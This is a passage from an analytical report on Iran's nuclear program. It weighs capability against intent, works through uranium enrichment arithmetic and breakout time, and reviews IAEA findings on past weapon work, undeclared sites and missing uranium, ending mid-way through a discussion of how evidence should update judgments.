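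Outsiders cannot settle the forgery claim with public evidence. Israel's hostility is a good reason to test its documents, but it does not prove them false. In 2008 the IAEA offered to work out ways for Iran to show that disputed activities were unrelated to nuclear weapons without exposing conventional military secrets. The agency made several specific proposals, but Iran did not provide the information requested. Iran's fear of handing over names and locations is easy to understand after the assassination of so many of its scientists, but its denials remain untested because it withheld the information.

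The sabotage claim has a similar weakness. When Iran suggested sabotage in a September 2023 letter, it argued from the lack of any other explanation, and it has published no evidence since. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents entered a Tehran warehouse and carried off an archive. But Grossi's report also linked particles from Turquz-Abad to material at the Tehran laboratory, a comparison Iran says it never received. If the match is real, a saboteur would have needed uranium like that in Iran's own sealed stock. For both of Iran's claims to be true, someone must have forged documents about secret sites and then planted uranium there for inspectors to find.

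## The view that capability should be judged instead of intent

Iran's account and the accusations against it both concern what Iran's leaders want, which outsiders cannot observe. Some officials therefore argue that governments should limit Iran's material and machines instead of trying to read its intentions. Their main reason is that intentions can change much faster than equipment. Within eighteen months, Iran's officials went from citing Khamenei's decree to saying it no longer existed, whereas a large enrichment plant takes years to build.

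Judging capability is also more practical. Squassoni points out that intelligence agencies can collect information about capabilities much more easily than about intentions, and that American agencies direct their resources mostly toward capabilities. In a country with a secret weapons program, very few people know the plans. She advised skepticism toward all judgments about intentions, which would cover both the 2005 claim that Iran was determined to build a bomb and the milder view of 2007.

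### Zero enrichment and red lines

The strictest version of this view would ban all enrichment in Iran. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, and Trump's administration later demanded zero enrichment in any final deal. A ban is simple to check because a single running centrifuge violates it, regardless of amount or purpose.

By October 2026 the American position had become less clear. Vice President JD Vance asked Iran for a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity. According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), he may have been retreating from the demand for zero enrichment or only describing a first step toward ending the war. Vance also asked why Iran would need uranium enriched to 60 percent if it did not want a weapon. He was treating capability as evidence of intent. A consistent defender of capability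 limits would want the uranium gone whatever Iran's answer.

Netanyahu drew his red line at a quantity of enriched uranium. In September 2012, he told the General Assembly that Iran might need only a few months to make a bomb's fuse and prepare the warhead, and could do it in a small hidden workshop, according to UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line'*. But enrichment requires thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which he called "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target." He wanted other governments to stop Iran before it finished medium enrichment, which he called the second stage and expected Iran to complete by the following summer at the latest. BICOM, a British pro-Israel research group, explained that completing this stage meant having enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment.

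Iran stayed below the line, partly by turning some of its 20 percent gas into oxide for reactor fuel. But the line did not limit centrifuges, and Iran installed thousands more, which would have shortened the remaining work if it had decided to break out.

### Hadley's proposal for intelligence estimates

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, wanted intelligence estimates to give more prominence to the questions that mattered most. *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) reports that Hadley suggested a pie chart of everything the United States would like to know about an issue. Each slice would be sized by how much the answer mattered to American interests, and the slices could also show what the agencies knew and did not know. In Hadley's chart for 2007, "Is Iran weaponizing?" would have been a significant slice, but smaller than "Is Iran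 enriching?" A graph could instead plot each event's likelihood against its importance.

The argument for giving enrichment more weight was that it would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. In 2007 Iran was probably still years from having enough highly enriched uranium for one, and Thomas Fingar called getting it the "pacing element" of the program. Treverton faults the published judgments for never explaining that the timing depended on the supply of bomb material rather than on the "well-understood engineering chore" of designing a weapon. Phillips makes the same argument using the Hiroshima bomb. Its American designers had more difficulty getting the uranium than designing the weapon, and were so sure of the design that they did not test it first.

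Within months, Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had also changed his emphasis. In February 2008 he told senators that enrichment and long-range missiles were the activities most relevant to producing nuclear weapons, according to INSS's *The Devaluation of the National Intelligence Estimate of the Iranian Threat*. The Washington Times (2008) quotes him as saying that, given another chance, he would be "very specific" about what Iran had canceled and what it had continued.

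Hadley's chart would probably have reduced the confusion over the 2007 Estimate, because readers would have seen that the agencies' most confident finding concerned the smaller question. But someone would have to decide the size of each slice by judging what matters most to the United States. That is partly a policy decision, and Kissinger had already accused the analysts of straying into policy.

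The sizes would also have to change over time. By early 2025, Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). Building the rest of the bomb, known as weaponization, would probably have taken months. Because weaponization had become the slower step, evidence that it had started would have been more valuable than another report of enrichment.

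### How much work 60 percent enrichment represents

The effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238 is called separative work. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the standard formula. A plant takes in a mass of uranium, the feed (F), and divides it into an enriched product (P) and depleted leftovers, known as tails (W). If f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, the separative work is:

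P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units, or SWU. The time a plant would need, in years, is the work required divided by the number of SWU it can perform in a year.

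The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its benchmark for one weapon. The table applies the formula to that amount, assuming that enrichment starts from natural uranium and leaves tails containing 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Separative work so far | Share of the work to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | 681 kg | 3,170 SWU | 59 percent |
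| 5 percent | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67 percent |
| 20 percent | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100 percent |

More than half of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 3.67 percent, the maximum under the 2015 deal. The early stages take the most effort because the plant has to process a large mass of uranium to collect a small amount of uranium-235.

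Goldston (2026) calculates in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that the share of enrichment work already done was even higher for the stock Iran actually held. On the eve of the June 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Producing it had taken about 55,330 SWU, and raising all of it to 90 percent would take only another 564, so Iran had already done about 99 percent of the work. The formula gives 564 SWU if the last step leaves tails enriched to 20 percent. Those tails would still be valuable, but a government in a hurry could set them aside and enrich them later.

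The IAEA's yardstick works out to one bomb for about every 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran increased stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium before Israeli attack*. Dividing Iran's 440.9 kilograms by 42 gives 10.5, the basis for the ten weapons that Reuters (2026) and many others report. Goldston counts nine because some uranium-235 would remain in the tails. Both totals depend on the yardstick, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb. An Iranian design might use a different amount.

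### How the 2015 deal arrived at one year

American officials said in 2015 that Iran would need two or three months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. The negotiators wanted to extend this to a year, so that other governments would have time to notice a breakout and respond. They then looked for a combination of limits that would achieve this.

By this formula, producing one weapon's worth of enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium and represents about 945 SWU of completed work. That would leave roughly 4,400 SWU for the 5,060 centrifuges Iran could use, which would take a full year if each centrifuge averaged about 0.87 SWU over that year.

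Glaser estimates that machines of this type can perform 2 to 3 SWU a year. At 2.5 SWU, breakout would have taken only about four months. But in practice Iran's first-generation centrifuges performed only around 1 SWU or slightly less, so a year was a reasonable estimate. This calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the cascades and assumes that Iran would use its natural uranium economically, although a government in a hurry could save enrichment work by wasting some.

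The negotiators had to limit the stock of uranium, the number of centrifuges and their type together, which Netanyahu's red line had not done, because each affected how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb. If Iran had been free to keep 681 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium, the same centrifuges would have needed about six months. If the centrifuges had instead been IR-6 machines, which do about 5 SWU a year each, they would have needed about two months.

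### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time includes only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Goldston cites the IAEA's estimate that a state could convert highly enriched uranium gas into finished metal parts in one to three weeks. The other components would take longer unless Iran had prepared them in advance. Squassoni wrote in 2007 that analysts generally assumed a state could complete weaponization within six months of obtaining the material. With a breakout time of one year, a first bomb could therefore take up to 18 months, though Iran could do much of the other work in secret while the centrifuges were running.

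The usual calculation of breakout time also assumes that Iran would enrich to 90 percent. Lyman (2025), a physicist, writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that uranium at 60 percent is already usable in a weapon once it has been turned into metal. If he is right, Iran had in practice completed breakout once it held enough 60 percent uranium for a bomb, even though its breakout time by the standard calculation was still some days.

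Secret plants are a larger gap in this argument. Goldston calculates from IAEA data that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges can perform about 912 SWU a year. Starting with 60 percent uranium, it could produce enough for a weapon every 25 days. Such a cascade would be much easier to hide than the plants with thousands of centrifuges that Netanyahu described. Inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, so Goldston considers it credible that Iran has one or more such cascades at an unknown site. The case for limiting enrichment because it is visible was stronger in 2012, before Iran had a large stock of 60 percent uranium.

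In 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but it has never let inspectors in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA expressed growing concern about the plant. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Gulf News journalist Stephen in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

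Finally, breakout time measures progress toward one bomb, and a government might want several before it revealed that it had any. A state that used its only bomb in a test would have none left to deter an attack. Goldston notes that after one successful test, Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium could supply eight more weapons. The pace would depend on Iran's centrifuges as well as its stock. Albright, Faragasso and Stricker (2024), in *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report*, estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for nine weapons in one month, 12 in two months, 13 in three and 14 in four. Output would slow after the first month because Iran would have used up its most enriched uranium and would have to start with less enriched material.

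By then, the time Iran needed to make a first bomb was a poor measure of the size of the threat. Cutting it from two weeks to one would have made little practical difference, while the number of weapons Iran could make within a month kept growing.

### What the 60 percent stock shows about purpose

People who would judge only capability do not need to know why Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent. Negotiators need to know the reason because a government will give up uranium it made as a bargaining chip more readily than uranium it plans to use.

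Iran has found almost no civilian use for its 60 percent enriched uranium. In May 2025, IAEA inspectors counted 408.6 kilograms of it in the form of gas ready for centrifuges. Only 2 kilograms were in any other form, mostly targets irradiated in Iran's Tehran research reactor. By comparison, Iran had put 45.5 kilograms of its 20 percent uranium into reactor fuel. In the previous three months, Iran had also cut its stock of 20 percent gas by more than half, largely by enriching it to 60 percent. A program that existed mainly to supply the research reactor would not have used up its fuel feedstock this way.

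Stephen quotes Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official, as saying in November 2026 that Iran still needed the material and might even enrich uranium to 90 percent for propulsion systems. Some navies run submarines on highly enriched uranium, but Iran has no nuclear-powered vessels. Larijani was not announcing a government decision.

The remaining explanations are preparation for a weapon, leverage in negotiations, and retaliation for sanctions, sabotage and diplomatic censure. The dates help distinguish between them.

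| Date | What Iran did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2019 | Stayed within the deal's main limits | Sanctions relief, until the United States left in May 2018 |
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its stock and enrichment level | A year of renewed American sanctions |
| January 2021 | Resumed enrichment to 20 percent | The assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November |
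| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent at Natanz | Sabotage that cut power to Natanz days earlier |
| November 2022 | Began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow | A critical resolution by the IAEA's board that week |
| December 2024 | Sharply raised output at Fordow | Another critical resolution two weeks earlier |

Retaliation fits the timing best. Each increase followed something Iran regarded as hostile, and Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before it broke any of the main limits. But retaliation doesn't explain why Iran chose this response. It could have expelled inspectors or restricted trade without making uranium close to weapon grade. Some steps also needed months of preparation, so a hostile act may have given Iran an occasion to do something it already wanted to do.

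The bargaining explanation better accounts for how Iran responded. Iran announced its increases and made the material where inspectors could measure it, which would make sense if it wanted to win larger concessions in a settlement. It began enriching to 60 percent just after talks on reviving the 2015 deal opened in Vienna. In mid-2023, during quiet contacts with Washington, it slowed production, then sped it up again at the end of the year. In November 2024 it offered to stop adding to the stock and began preparing to do so. The board passed its resolution anyway, and Iran increased production.

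Iran again offered to trade its enriched uranium during the 2026 war. Goldston quotes Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, telling CBS in March that Iran had been ready to dilute it, which he called "a big concession". Iran has since taken a harder line, and in November the head of its Supreme National Security Council insisted that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The two positions are compatible, since Iran could dilute the uranium at home. A refusal to trade the uranium is also weak evidence against the bargaining explanation, because a country that was bargaining would refuse an offer it thought too low. Iran's answer to an offer that included both sanctions relief and some enrichment would be better evidence.

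Iran's conduct from 2016 to 2019 is hard to explain as a steady effort to build a weapon. It gave up most of its enriched uranium, accepted unusually close monitoring, and kept to the nuclear deal's terms even after the United States had left. Its leaders could have been waiting for the limits to expire, but a government in a hurry to build a weapon would be unlikely to give up so much progress. Later, Iran built up no stock of uranium enriched to 90 percent. It had installed equipment for making uranium metal at Isfahan, but as of May 2025 the IAEA found that Iran had never put nuclear material into the equipment.

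However, the material was also a good bargaining chip because it was useful for a weapon. A stock of reactor fuel would have worried nobody, but each addition to the 60 percent stock brought Iran closer to a bomb, whether or not its leaders meant to build one. The record is therefore consistent with a hedging strategy in which Iran used enrichment for leverage and timed its steps in response to attacks and penalties. It can be explained without a decision to build a weapon, though by June 2025 Iran would have needed very little further enrichment to carry out such a decision.

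### The objection that limits punish lawful hedgers

A state that hedges under safeguards may be breaking no rule, but a demand for zero enrichment treats it like one that has been caught building a bomb. Other countries enrich uranium without facing this demand, and nobody requires Japan to stay a year away from a weapon. Choosing which countries to limit, and how strictly, therefore still requires the judgment about intent that the limits were supposed to replace. States with large, lawful data centers could make the same complaint about a cap on AI hardware.

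A state that regards a limit as an unfair accusation may reject it, as Iran did when the Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment. In June 2026, during talks to end the war, Iran's official news agency said the government would press for a final agreement that recognized its right to enrich and let it keep its enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. A rejected limit constrains a state only if other governments enforce it through sanctions or bombing, and in Iran inspectors had less access after both.

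Defenders of capability limits can reply that a state may accept stricter limits than the law requires if it gets something in return, and that doing so is not an admission of guilt. Iran refused for nearly a decade to obey an order to stop enrichment entirely. In 2015 it agreed to restrictions far tighter than the treaty's in exchange for sanctions relief and a working enrichment plant, and it kept to them for more than three years. This is good evidence that a state hedging within the law will accept limits that provide a margin of safety, and it counts against making a total ban the opening demand.

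But if a state accepts an agreement for its benefits, the agreement is likely to last only as long as they do. The United States' withdrawal in 2018 removed much of Iran's reason to comply and made a later violation harder to interpret. An agreed limit gives other governments a clear act to watch for, because a state that crosses it while the others keep their promises reveals something about its intentions. Iran crossed the limits after more than a year without the promised relief, so it could have wanted a weapon or only the deal back.

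## What the IAEA found about weapon work

Work on the weapon itself has fewer innocent explanations than enrichment does. The IAEA has investigated such work since the early 2000s. Its findings about what Iran did before 2004 have become more detailed and more serious over time, but it has found far less about later years.

### From the 2005 documents to the 2011 annex

In 2005 a member state told the agency about a large collection of documents on three Iranian projects. One concerned "green salt", a uranium compound that Iran could have turned into feed for centrifuges or into metal. The others concerned tests of high explosives and a redesign of the Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. The agency called the collection the "alleged studies" documentation.

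Iran and the agency agreed in August 2007 on a plan for settling their disputes. By February 2008 the agency had closed six questions, which left the alleged studies and a few related matters unresolved. The agency showed Iran some of the documents that spring, and Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organizations but dismissed the documents as forgeries, mainly because of flaws in their form and format. Iran stopped discussing the subject substantively after August 2008.

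In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran any connection between the green salt project and the missile work. Documents it saw later connected the two and suggested that Iran had planned to use the uranium in the new warhead. In November 2011 Amano published an annex that set out the evidence in twelve areas, from management and purchasing to preparations for a nuclear test.

According to the annex, member states told the IAEA that senior Iranian officials had issued a "halt order" in late 2003 because of growing concern about the security situation in Iraq and neighboring countries. This fits the 2007 Estimate's emphasis on exposure less well than Kissinger's explanation, that Iran stopped because it feared the American army next door. But the agency did not name these states, so outsiders can't tell whether their information was independent of the intelligence behind the Estimate.

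### How the agency tested the evidence

The documentation on the alleged studies ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The agency found that it also contained the routine correspondence that people working on a project send one another. A state had supplied the documents, and the agency questioned it about its forensic tests and underlying sources. The agency concluded that forgery was unlikely because the material was so extensive and complex.

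More than ten member states supplied other information, including purchasing and financial records, details of foreign travel, safety paperwork and documents on making explosive parts. The agency added satellite images, scientific papers, interviews and its own inspection results. It compared people, organizations, dates and technical content across these sources and judged the information "overall, credible".

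The IAEA confirmed through three separate routes, including a meeting with him, that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. According to a member state, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. Iran later acknowledged his presence but said he had come to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced with explosives. One of his publications also helped the agency confirm the dimensions of an explosives chamber that member states said Iran had installed at the Parchin military complex.

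The agency also tried to work out what the redesigned missile would carry. With experts from states that had not supplied the documents, it compared six possible payloads, including a chemical weapon, ordinary explosives and a satellite. The plans called for several detonators and a burst in the air, and the payload chamber had no way to release its contents. The experts ruled out every non-nuclear payload that a military might want to explode in the air. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons program, so the dispute was mostly about whether the documents were genuine.

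These checks make a wholesale forgery hard to believe, but they don't establish that every document is sound. Several governments can pass on a report that came from one original source, and a skilled forger would use real names and dates. The agency has also made mistakes. In 2011 it reported that Iran had conducted large explosives experiments in the region of Marivan, a town near the Iraqi border, but by 2015 it had decided that "Marivan" was the name of a test location. Iran's diplomats now say the bunker at that location is at Abadeh, hundreds of kilometers southeast of the town. The experiments may still have taken place, but inspectors who relied on the 2011 description would have gone to the wrong part of the country.

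### The twelve areas and the 2015 verdict

Ten rounds of talks between the IAEA and Iran from January 2012 to May 2013 produced no concrete results. In November 2013 Iran agreed to cooperate step by step, and it eventually accepted 18 practical measures, only three of which concerned possible weapon work. Under the road map of July 2015, Iran gave written answers in August, the agency sent questions in September, and meetings and site visits continued until mid-October. Amano reported his findings in December in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

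| Area | What the agency reported in 2011 | Civilian or conventional explanation | Verdict in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | A Defense Ministry research center, then the Amad Plan, then successor bodies under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Iran said the center prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents; it denied that the Amad Plan was a weapons program | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suited to coordinating weapon-related work; later work was not coordinated |
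| Purchasing | Attempts to buy high-speed switches, cameras and neutron sources, among other items | All have other uses; Iran said it had wanted one camera for conventional work and never bought it | Nothing new; no known attempts after 2007 |
| Uranium supply | Plans for a source of uranium outside safeguards | Iran said a suspect mine, at Gchine, belonged to its declared program | No sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late; the green salt process was technically flawed |
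| Uranium parts | A 15-page document on making uranium metal hemispheres; preparatory work without uranium | Iran said a smuggling network had sent the document unasked | No activity directly traceable to the document or to the network's bomb design |
| Detonators | Fast detonators developed in 2002 and 2003 | Safer handling of explosives; oil and gas drilling | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing use elsewhere |
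| Setting off the main charge | A system for starting an explosion at many points; a large hemispherical test in 2003 | Conventional munitions | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a few other uses |
| Explosive tests of a mock core | Substitute metal parts and a test chamber at Parchin | Iran said the building stored chemicals for explosives | The evidence does not support Iran's account of the building |
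| Computer models | Models of a nuclear device in 2008 and 2009 | Some modeling methods also serve reactor research and conventional weapons | Iran modeled a device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in an incomplete and fragmented way |
| Neutron source | Small capsules to start the chain reaction; possible work from 2006 | Iran described general neutron research and denied work on this type of source | No firm conclusion; one sign of manufacture was weaker than the agency had thought |
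| Preparing a test | Firing trials over a long distance; a document on test safety | The agency recorded none | Nothing new |
| Fitting to a missile | Engineering studies for a new payload on the Shahab-3 | Iran called the files easy to fabricate; the studies could suit another payload | Two workshops named in the files exist; nothing else new |
| Arming and firing | A prototype system for a burst in the air or on impact | Iran called the evidence "an animation game" | Nothing new |

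Where the agency had learned nothing new, it neither confirmed nor withdrew the 2011 information. Inspectors found that the features and equipment of the two workshops matched the descriptions in the documents. This modestly supports the documents' authenticity, since a forger would have needed good local knowledge to describe the workshops correctly, but the existence of a workshop doesn't establish what its staff made.

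Amano concluded overall that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency's later findings make that description look too mild.

### Detonators with more than one use

Exploding bridgewire detonators can fire almost simultaneously, as an implosion weapon requires, and are safer to handle than some other types. Iran has never denied this work, so the question is why it developed them.

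In 2008 Iran told the IAEA that the detonators were for civilian and conventional military purposes, and handed over a conference paper by two Iranian researchers. In a fuller account in 2014, Iran said its Defense Ministry had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators to prevent accidents with explosives. Iran listed five such accidents, but the agency found that they did not fit the period and were unrelated to the detonator program. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which did fit the period, though at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

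Iran also said its oil and gas industry had needed the detonators since about 2007 to cut equipment deep inside wells. According to Iran, the industry dropped the idea in 2008 because of the agency's interest and returned to it in 2013. The agency accepted that drilling companies use such detonators. But this need arose too late to explain work done in 2002 and 2003, and the agency noted that Iran had not explained what it did between 2000 and 2003.

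In 2011 the agency wrote that the detonators had few uses outside nuclear weapons, but in 2015 it acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use was growing. Inspectors who found such detonators in a new program today would therefore learn less than they would have in 2002. Iran's early work, however, should be judged by how rarely other industries used them at the time.

The surrounding evidence matters more than the detonators. A member state reported that Iran had tested whether its firing equipment would work over a long distance, with the device down a deep shaft. This alone would prove little, because oil companies also set off charges deep underground. But the alleged studies also contained a document in Farsi on the safety and logistics of a nuclear test, which an oil company would not need.

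### The chamber at Parchin

Inspectors went to Parchin twice in 2005 after a member state reported explosives tests there. They used satellite images to choose where to look and found nothing relevant. By 2011 member states had told the agency that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel cylinder at the complex and then put up a building around it. The inspectors had not visited that building in 2005. The IAEA assessed that the cylinder could contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough to test an implosion design with a substitute for the uranium core.

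The agency first asked to see the building in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering it, replacing walls and part of the roof, and releasing large amounts of liquid from it. Workers demolished five other structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area. The director general and his head of safeguards did not go inside until 20 September 2015, more than three years after the request. They saw recent renovation, an oddly shaped floor and an unfinished ventilation system, but no chamber.

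Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency tested samples from it and found none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long storage should have left. The renovation could have removed those traces, which weakens this evidence against Iran's account. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there.

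The older satellite images are stronger evidence. In October 2015 Iran produced an aerial photograph to dispute the agency's images. The agency then acquired more satellite images from several sources that supported the earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood at the site in the summer of 2000. It concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account, and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. It could not establish what, if anything, Iran had tested there.

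### The four undeclared sites

After Israel took the Tehran archive in 2018, the agency asked about four places Iran had never declared. Inspectors visited Turquz-Abad in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. They saw no point in returning to Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had cleared and leveled years before. The particles were important because the agency had collected them itself. Iran could not dismiss them as forgeries, as it could the documents, and suggested sabotage instead.

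*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA's quarterly report of February 2025, sets out the agency's view of each site. On 31 May, Rafael Grossi sent the board the more comprehensive assessment it had requested, which Albright and colleagues analyzed in detail.

By 2022, the agency had concluded that workers at Lavisan-Shian drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes, and chemically treated the flakes at least twice. In May 2025, according to Albright and colleagues, it added that the uranium went into small neutron sources, which Iran then tested inside scaled-down implosion systems. The Jerusalem Post, citing Albright's analysis, dates two tests to 15 February and 3 July 2003.

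**Marivan.** The agency assessed that Iran carried out four tests of full-scale hemispherical implosion systems here in 2003. It also believes Iran was planning a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of the weapon-grade core. Albright and colleagues say this is commonly the last test before a state builds the weapon. The agency does not know whether Iran carried it out.

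**Varamin.** The agency believes this was a pilot plant from 1999 to 2003, used to process uranium ore and convert it, on a laboratory scale, into the compounds needed for enrichment. When Iran closed the plant, it sorted the equipment into 13 shipping containers and classed five of them as essential. Iran had planned a larger plant, but the agency has no information on whether it was built.

**Turquz-Abad.** Iran stored containers here from 2009 to 2018, and the agency believes that some were removed intact to an unknown location. Some of the particles found here contained enriched uranium, which the work at Varamin cannot explain. The Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran (2025) refers to uranium enriched up to 18 percent and writes that neither Iran nor the agency has an explanation for where it came from, apart from Iran's theory of sabotage.

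The agency concluded that three locations had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). It is not entirely clear which three. Grossi used the phrase after naming Varamin, Marivan and Turquz-Abad in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Albright and colleagues list Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and treat Turquz-Abad as a later storage site. Their list fits the dates better, because Iran started using Turquz-Abad only after the program had ended.

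Kelsey Davenport argues in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* that the May assessment mostly added detail to what people already knew. The agency had indeed reported a coordinated effort in 2015, but some of the new details show that the work went further than it had reported then. In 2015 the agency had found no sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared, but it now describes an undeclared conversion plant. The agency also now counts four full-scale tests of the explosives system in hemispherical form, although Iran repeated in 2015 that it had never conducted one. A team that had conducted those tests and was preparing for a cold test had gone well past feasibility studies.

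### Site clearance as evidence

Parchin was not the only place that changed before inspectors could examine it properly.

| Site | What the agency or outside analysts saw | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran cleared and leveled the site in late 2003 and early 2004 | The city took the land for an expressway |
| Varamin | Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004 | It altered one building for a new use |
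| Turquz-Abad | Scraping and landscaping began in November 2018 | A tenant made minor changes at the landlord's request |
| Marivan | Iran razed a support area after the agency asked for access in 2019, and later a bunker | Scavengers tore down an abandoned building for its metal; the bunker was a depot for defusing munitions |

Any one of these explanations could be true, but it is much less likely that all of them are, especially since the work at Parchin and Marivan came after the IAEA requested access. Albright and colleagues report that the agency also found conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask. Iran could have used those questions to prepare the site and its answers in advance.

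Clearance is good evidence that Iran had something to hide, but poor evidence of what its leaders wanted afterward. A government that still meant to build a bomb would have a strong reason to hide its past work, but so would one that had given up on weapons, because discovery could bring sanctions. Some of what Iran concealed may also have been conventional military research.

Clearing the Lavisan-Shian site also helped Iran. In January 2022 the IAEA stopped pursuing its questions about the site, partly because nothing was left to examine, but it kept its conclusion that Iran had used undeclared uranium there.

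### The missing uranium

The neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian required uranium metal, which the agency traces to the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Iran secretly made uranium metal there in a series of experiments in the 1990s, and later declared the metal and the leftover waste. When inspectors measured this material in August 2011, they found 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared, a shortfall of about 7 percent.

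By December 2015 the agency was describing the shortfall as "a possible discrepancy of several kilogrammes". It had reexamined the figures in 2014 and concluded that the amount fell within the uncertainties of measurement and accounting. Member states had also reported that the Amad Plan had kilograms of uranium metal available, and the agency judged that any such amount would have fallen within the same uncertainties. Its measurements were not precise enough to determine whether uranium was missing.

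The question reopened after Iran dissolved the material in 2022, perhaps because inspectors can usually measure uranium more accurately in a well-mixed solution than in uneven lumps of waste. The waste held less uranium than Iran had declared, and in May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement errors could not explain a gap in the accounts of the old experiments. That August and September, it told Iran that the gap was larger than it had first thought.

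According to Albright and colleagues, the agency assessed in May 2025 that the experiments had produced about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, and that the metal used for the neutron sources came from this amount. It could not determine whether Iran had used up the rest or mixed it back into declared material, or whether it was still missing.

The 2011 figure of 19.8 kilograms is the shortfall between the uranium Iran declared and what inspectors measured, counting metal and waste together. The 2025 figure of 10 kilograms is an estimate of how much metal Iran made without declaring it. The two figures shouldn't be treated as the same uranium, but they could be connected. If Iran hid 10 kilograms of metal by overstating how much uranium was in the waste, inspectors would later have measured about 10 kilograms less than the declared total. That would explain about half of the 2011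 shortfall, and the rest would be due to measurement error or other losses.

The two checks match on the laboratory, the experiments and the direction of the error, but not on the amount. Iran declared 302.7 kilograms for the material it dissolved in 2022, 32 kilograms more than the total inspectors checked in 2011, so the two checks may not have covered exactly the same items.

Iran could not have made a bomb core from ten kilograms of natural uranium, which contains only about 70 grams of uranium-235. The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The metal matters because the agency believes Iran used some of it in work on a neutron source that operates inside an imploding device, and such a source has very few uses apart from a weapon.

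### How much a sign should change a judgment

A sign helps to separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. This difference in likelihood is the sign's diagnostic value.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is building a weapon and a 70 percent chance that it is only hedging. Of 1,000 such states, 300 would be builders and 700 would be hedgers. If 80 percent of builders and 60 percent of hedgers develop fast detonators, 240 builders and 420 hedgers would have them. An analyst who finds the detonators should therefore put the chance that the state is building a weapon at 240 in 660, or 36 percent, only slightly higher than before.

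Now suppose that 80 percent of builders but only 5 percent of hedgers prepare a cold test. This gives 240 builders and 35 hedgers, so the estimate rises to 240 in 275, or 87 percent. Both signs are equally common among builders, so the estimate rises only because hedgers show this one less often.

The general rule uses odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign in a builder ÷ chance of the sign in a hedger)

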